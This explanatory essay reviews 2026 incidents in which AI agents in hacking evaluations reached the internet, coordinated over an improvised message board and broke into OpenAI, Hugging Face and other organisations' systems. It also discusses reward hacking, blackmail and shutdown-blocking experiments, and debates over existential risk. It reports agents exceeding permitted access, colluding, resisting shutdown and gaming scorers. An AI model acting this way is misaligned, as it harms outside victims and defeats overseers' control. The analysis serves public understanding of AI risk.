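In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. It had switched off some of the usual safeguards to see what the models could do. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that AI agents, copies of a model that carry out computer tasks on their own, were supposed to work in isolation. Instead, they found a way to leave each other messages, reached the internet, and broke into the research systems of OpenAI and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Most of the agents responsible were running an unreleased research model.

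METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the clearest picture of the scale. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, worked with a researcher from another group, Redwood Research. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them used the improvised message board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 joined the attack.

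Many of these agents had impossible tasks. Before the incident, no OpenAI model had solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. Those tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI concluded that its agents rarely gave up, and that some took bigger risks the longer they worked.

OpenAI also blames reward hacking, or getting a high score in a way the designers didn't intend. It illustrated its account with the same boat-racing game the forum user had linked to nine years earlier. It found two other causes in the models' behaviour, which were that agents communicated without permission and took on one another's goals. One agent wrote that it shouldn't harm real systems and paused, then carried on after another agent posted "GO".

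Accounts of the agents' goal have changed. Fortune (2026) reported in July that they were looking for the answers to their test in Hugging Face's data. METR later found that they had already worked out how to produce the answers. But they believed an automatic scorer would also check their method, and most of the attack seems to have been an attempt to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's scorer didn't check the method, so the attack didn't improve their scores.

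Not every agent that found the board took part. One wrote that what it saw there was "clearly unethical" and that it would not join in. A few tried to stop others from copying private data.

OpenAI then tested how much the set-up mattered. When a model ran with the instructions and surrounding software that customers get, its tendency to break into infrastructure during the same evaluation could fall more than a hundredfold. This is the best evidence that the attack doesn't show how OpenAI's products normally behave, although OpenAI has an interest in the result. The reduction may also be less reassuring when a company runs tens of thousands of agents at once, since a single agent started the message board that the others joined.

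METR acknowledges that its investigation was limited. Three people spent six days at OpenAI and looked mostly at one week of events. OpenAI could remove anything that wasn't already public, though METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the text says so. There was far too much material for three people to read, so they relied on AI agents that were often unreliable. The commenter of 2017, by contrast, had imagined experimenters watching a slow system and understanding each step.

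### Anthropic's three incidents

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations during hacking tests. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler notes that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet and found six that were affected (about one in 23,500).

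The low rate is somewhat reassuring, but the delay in finding the incidents is not. According to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*, the earliest dated from April, but Anthropic did not begin its review until 23 July. It then identified all three within about a day.

These incidents differ from the attack on Hugging Face because somebody had set up the tests wrongly, and the models mistakenly assumed at first that everything they could reach was part of a simulation. Paganini (2026), in *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations*, adds that three models were involved and that each behaved differently once there was evidence that the targets were real. A model that is told to attack a simulated company and attacks a real one by mistake is less worrying than a model that continues after seeing evidence that the company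 is real.

### How much of the 2017 test has been met?

| What the two users named in 2017 | What people have seen since | Has it been met? |
|---|---|---|
| A general-purpose system of a kind that researchers were then building | Large language models, which are general-purpose but work differently from the designs the commenter listed | In spirit |
| An attempt to escape from a test environment | Agents that reached the internet and outside systems in July 2026 | Yes, though through real weaknesses that nobody had planted as bait |
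| Self-preservation at all costs | Models that blocked a shutdown or blackmailed an executive in some runs | Partly, since clear instructions often stopped it |
| Software that finds security flaws and takes over systems | The attack on Hugging Face | Yes |
| Technical reasons to expect the same in larger settings | OpenAI's finding that elaborate cheating became more common during one training run and was rewarded | Weakly |
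| A system that could cause a cataclysm | None | No |

The forum user who said software could take over computer systems was right. The commenter was wrong to expect that no system would try to escape, but nobody has met their original demand for an AI that could cause a cataclysm.

### Are people reading too much into it?

Doubters can object that experimenters design scenarios to produce the result they want. In Anthropic's story, the researchers gave the executive a secret affair, a plan to replace the model and an email account that the model could read. That is a good reason not to treat 96% as the chance that a model will blackmail somebody in an ordinary office. The experiment still has value, as car crash tests do, but it shows what a model can do under pressure. The objection is much weaker for the attack on Hugging Face, which nobody scripted.

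Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) make a more searching criticism in *Lessons from a Chimp*. They work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI, so they can't easily be accused of ignoring the subject. They compare research on AI "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that people didn't intend, with 1970s attempts to teach language to apes.

A chimpanzee called Washoe became famous for making the signs for "water" and "bird" near a swan. She may have invented a name for swans, or signed about the water and then about the bird. Herbert Terrace, who ran a similar project with a chimpanzee called Nim, reviewed the video recordings and concluded in 1979 that many of Nim's signs copied or responded to his teachers' signs. Summerfield and colleagues think the ape researchers attributed human traits to animals too readily, relied too much on anecdotes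 and lacked a strong theory of what they were testing. They think research on AI scheming risks the same mistakes.

In the reports on Hugging Face, an agent finds the message board and writes "OH MY GOD!" This is weak evidence that anything in the machine resembles excitement, because language models learn from text that people wrote. METR included more than 100 excerpts from the agents' reasoning in a private report, but OpenAI allowed it to publish only thirty word for word. Readers can't tell how typical those thirty are of more than a thousand very long transcripts.

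But we would know the main facts, such as that agents entered systems without permission, even if the agents had written nothing about their reasons. Their reasons matter for predicting what such agents will do next. An agent that breaks rules only when stuck on an impossible test should become safer when somebody fixes the test, but one that has learned to gather access and passwords because they are generally useful might misbehave in many other settings. OpenAI found some agents gathering access and passwords for the benefit of the group.

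Adrien Carreira, who helped write the technical report from Hugging Face, one of the victims, also gave a less alarming account. He told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had been somewhat cautious. This is a fair answer to anyone who imagines a machine that hates people, but most serious warnings about AI are that a system may do harm while pursuing some other goal, as these agents did when they attacked a company over a test score.

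Doubters can also argue that these incidents may reflect careless security and tell us nothing new about AI, since a better-sealed test environment would have kept the agents in. Bad testing explains how the agents could get out, but not why they did. In OpenAI's case, some agents wrote that what they were doing was probably outside the scope of their task and did it anyway. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company concluded its failure was as much one of alignment (whether a system's goals match its makers') as of security. Bad testing explains more of what happened at Anthropic. Lowenstein Sandler seems about right that two disclosures in nine days don't establish a pattern across the industry, but do show that the risk is no longer hypothetical.

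It is harder to say what would have happened in a different setting. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigations of such incidents to find out whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour, whether the planned fixes would address the cause, and whether the agent would have done something worse in other circumstances. A full investigation could take weeks or months.

### Checkpoints on the way to extinction

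A doubter can accept everything in the reports and still reply that breaking into a company's servers is very far from killing eight billion people. The best-developed version of this reply predates the incidents. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concede in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* that a superintelligent AI could in principle cause extinction, but argue that it would first have to pass a series of checkpoints at which people would see the danger growing and could step in.

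They start from the ways one species has driven another to extinction: competing with it for resources, hunting or over-consuming it, or changing its environment. They say that AI does none of these at present.

- **Resources.** People supply AI with its electricity, chips and buildings. It could do without us only if machines ran the mines, the ships, the power stations and the chip factories, and robotics is advancing much more slowly than software. Until then, a superintelligent AI would want to keep us alive, as we want to keep the plants that make our oxygen.
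- **Hunting.** An AI could kill huge numbers of people if it controlled weapons of mass destruction. Governments would have to build such weapons first, and we should stop them whether or not the AI is superintelligent.
- **Environment.** Data centres use energy, but they don't build themselves, so people can decide how many there are.

Richards and his co-authors consider the objection that an AI might persuade people to do these things for it. They answer that the best defence is to work on the manipulation and scams that already exist. They want research on extinction to continue, but at a lower priority than work on climate change, nuclear war and pandemics.

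This position is more reasonable than the demand for demonstration, because it specifies earlier signs that people could survive seeing rather than requiring a working example of extinction. It rests, in effect, on the claim that a survivable warning is very likely to come in time, and whether waiting is sensible depends on how likely that is.

Swoboda and colleagues divide the checkpoints into those that come before anyone builds a superintelligence and those that come after. They find the later ones unconvincing. A system far better than people at almost everything could earn money on financial markets, persuade people to help it, break into computer systems, and store copies of itself in case somebody tried to switch it off. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, asked in 2016, "Don't you think humans would notice this happening?" Swoboda and colleagues think he underestimated how hard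 it would be to notice what was happening and to shut the system down.

Their reply depends heavily on the definition of superintelligence. Defining a system as better than people at planning and persuasion makes it easy to say that it would get round any obstacle, but the system would need more than intelligence to build a chip factory. Richards and his co-authors can accept that a superintelligence would be very persuasive and still doubt that it could replace the world's industry before anyone objected.

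The events of 2026 provide some evidence on the disputed points, though they involved nothing like a superintelligence. They support Swoboda and colleagues on access, because the agents got into Hugging Face without anyone giving them access. They also suggest that people are slower to notice than Schmidt assumed. In late May, a team at OpenAI saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet. The leaders who dealt with a related security problem on 5 July didn't know how significant this was, and the tests resumed. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, but OpenAI didn't connect it with its own agents until 20 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI wasn't running its monitoring software on these tests. It believes, with hindsight, that the version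 it was using by late August would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in.

On shutdown, the evidence so far favours the doubters. The runs stopped when OpenAI began shutting them down. OpenAI could isolate the research model, and nobody has reported that agents had hidden copies of it elsewhere.

Swoboda and colleagues think the most promising checkpoint is the one before anyone builds a superintelligence. Steven Pinker's version of it is simply not to build a dangerous machine. But people would have to recognise that they were about to build one, and then agree not to. AI models often develop abilities that nobody predicted, and companies have commercial reasons to play down a danger. Swoboda and colleagues point out that no leading laboratory joined the six-month pause proposed in a 2023 open letter.

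Since Swoboda and colleagues wrote, OpenAI has paused some of its training. After the attack, it temporarily stopped reinforcement learning, or training by reward, on its latest models intended for release, and in late August it was still holding back its largest planned training run. So a survivable incident did make a developer slow down, as the checkpoints argument predicts. The evidence would be stronger if competitors had been forced to make the same choice, because Swoboda and colleagues doubt that rivals would agree.

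The checkpoints argument also leaves out some routes to disaster. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that the main danger is the power that superintelligent AI would give to whoever uses it, whether or not the AI escapes control. He imagines a member of a doomsday cult asking an AI for help designing a virus. In the 1990s, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to bring about an apocalypse and attacked people with nerve gas. A cult with a very capable AI wouldn't need automated mines or chip factories, because it wouldn't care what happened to the AI afterwards.

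Nielsen thinks the best reply to his own scenario is that people have usually dealt with the dangers of technology as they appeared, and could do so here by controlling laboratory equipment and screening orders for viral DNA. He expects this approach to keep working for most problems in the short term. But he is unsure whether institutions can keep up if AI greatly speeds up science, a question that depends more on the pace of progress than on whether any machine rebels.

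### Is it fair to ask for a bigger example?

Doubters who are shown an example sometimes ask for a larger one because the claim itself is large, though this can look like evasion. An AI that steals passwords proves the claim that AI will one day do so, but it shows only one step of the longer argument that AI will end humanity.

Suppose a doubter thinks a catastrophe requires three things: AI systems must be willing to break into systems they have no permission to enter, be able to stay hidden for a long time, and then use their position to take control from people. The doubter gives the first a 10% chance, and each of the others a 10% chance if those before it are true. The chance of catastrophe is then 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. If an incident proves the first and the other two estimates stay the same, the chance rises to 1%. The doubter can fairly say that this is still unlikely and ask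 for evidence about the remaining steps, but they have to admit that the danger is now ten times as probable as they had thought.

A doubter can honestly say that the incident changes nothing only if they expected such incidents all along, and so already gave the first step a probability near 100%. The 2017 commenter can't say this, because they wrote that they expected no system to try to escape. They can still ask for a bigger example, because throughout the thread they distinguished buggy software from a machine that exterminates its makers.

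People who worry about AI can be evasive too. If they treat every misbehaving agent as confirmation of their theory and say every well-behaved one is only waiting for a chance to misbehave, no test can count against them. They should say what they would have expected to see if they were wrong. The agents that refused to join the attack and the shutdown that worked are at least weak evidence against their theory.

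### Examples that nobody can or should show

The requests for a bigger example can't lead to a full demonstration of extinction. Any smaller example leaves out the last step, the one doubters dispute, and extinction itself would leave no one to convince. A doubter who won't accept less is therefore asking for proof that couldn't come in time even if the warning were true. Richards and his co-authors avoid this problem by naming signs that would appear earlier, as the commenter did by asking for a test in a simulated world.

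Some examples could be given, but giving them would be dangerous. When the commenter asked for the code of an evil AI, another user replied that nobody who had it would publish it, because keeping it away from people would matter more than winning an argument. Nielsen describes a real case. Ted Taylor, a leading designer of American nuclear weapons, told the writer John McPhee that he knew of a bomb design too simple to describe safely. Taylor didn't reveal the design, but McPhee published the remark, and it prompted at least two people to work out plausible designs of their own. As far as anyone knows, nobody has built them, but it was risky even to say that such a design existed.

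In the same thread, a user worried that convincing governments of the danger of AI would also convince them of its power, and so start an arms race.

A problem with secrecy is that anyone can claim to have evidence too dangerous to reveal. Outside investigators can help by examining the evidence and reporting only the conclusions, as METR did for the attack on Hugging Face. Readers then have to trust the investigators. METR admitted it was aware that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in the future. This affected some of its decisions about wording and what to leave out, though it stands by its findings.

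### Why a safe example may fail to persuade

A demonstration that is safe enough to perform is inherently limited in its power to persuade. An expert who doubts the danger can look at the program and its training and say that its behavior was predictable. Because the expert saw no harm and nothing surprising, they see no reason to change their mind.

This reaction is sometimes justified. If researchers tell a system to pursue a goal at any cost and it does, they have mostly shown that it follows instructions. But almost any behaviour looks obvious once somebody has explained it, so people easily overestimate how well they would have predicted it. A machine can also be dangerous even when we can explain why it behaves as it does.

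People doubt the danger for different reasons, and one demonstration can address only some of them. Palisade's experiment might persuade somebody who thought that no model would interfere with its own shutdown, but not somebody who accepts that models misbehave and trusts companies to keep them contained. For that second person, the most relevant part of the attack on Hugging Face is probably that people at OpenAI had seen the signs in May and the tests went on. And if somebody thinks that governments would always step in before many people died, only a disaster could prove them wrong.

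Nielsen traces much of the disagreement to how much proof people want. Some want direct proof of catastrophe, while others, including him, think simplified models and rough arguments can justify deep concern. He compares this with climate science in the early 20th century, when Svante Arrhenius and Knut Ångström reached opposite conclusions about carbon dioxide because they trusted different simple models. Satisfactory models began to appear in the 1950s and 1960s, and scientists reached today's consensus in the 1980s and 1990s. Nielsen thinks the study of superintelligence still relies on simple models and may never get far beyond them, because nobody can predict in detail what a much cleverer system would do.

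Some demonstrations settle a question. Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry at the US Naval Academy, told President Truman in 1945 that the atomic bomb would never go off, and said he spoke as an expert in explosives. The test in New Mexico that July proved him wrong because he had made a specific prediction beforehand. He still doubted that the bomb would be as effective as people expected, but that was a different claim. Experimenters could do the same for AI on a smaller scale by asking doubters and worriers to write down what they expect a model to do before anyone runs the test. Those who predicted correctly would have good reason not to change their minds, and the others could no longer claim that the result had been obvious.
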